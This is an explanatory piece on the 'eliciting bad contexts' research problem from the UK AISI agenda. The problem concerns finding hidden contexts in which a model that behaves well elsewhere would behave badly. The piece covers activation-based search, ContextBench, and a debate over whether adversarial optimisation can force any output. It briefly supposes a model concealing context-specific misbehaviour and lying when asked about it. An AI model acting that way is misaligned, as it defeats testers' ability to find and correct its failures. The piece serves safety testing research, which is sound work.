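Suppose the date assistant calculates every deadline correctly except on one company's contracts, where its answer is one day late. A tester who varies only the dates will never see this error. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving et al., 2025) describes the general problem. A model behaves well in context A but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would behave badly, and a tester who is given A has to find B. UK AISI includes this problem in its research agenda and asks whether a model contains enough information to construct such contexts.

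B is easy to confirm if the tester can recognise bad behaviour, as a calendar program can recognise a wrong deadline. The tester only has to run the model on B and check the output. Finding B is much harder. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Asking the model for B may not help, since a model that conceals its behaviour could also give a false answer. Even an honest model might detect that a bad context exists but be unable to write it out.

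Irving and colleagues expect that a solution will need access to the model's internals. A tester might look for a pattern of activations linked to the bad behaviour, then alter the text of A until that pattern becomes strong. When they published the proposal in January 2025, none of the approaches worked yet. *ContextBench* (2025) tests one part of the idea, which is whether a method can produce fluent text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature. It includes 205 such features from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Even if a method succeeds, the tester still has to show that the feature is connected to bad behaviour.

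A commenter on the proposal objects that enough optimisation can make any language model say almost anything. By one estimate, controlling the internal representation of a single input token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Every model would then have some context that makes it misbehave, and finding one would be little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but think there is still a meaningful difference between forcing a model to misbehave and finding a situation in which it would do so without an attack. A contract that names the company is such a situation, whereas a page of meaningless symbols that makes the assistant print a wrong date is an attack. Many inputs fall between these, and nobody has yet given a definition that separates the two.

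UK AISI suggests starting with a much simpler case, a small circuit built on top of rules of thumb, and asking whether there is a nontrivial way to find its bad contexts. If a method worked on real models, developers could add the contexts it found to the training data, so that training covered more of the situations that arise in use.
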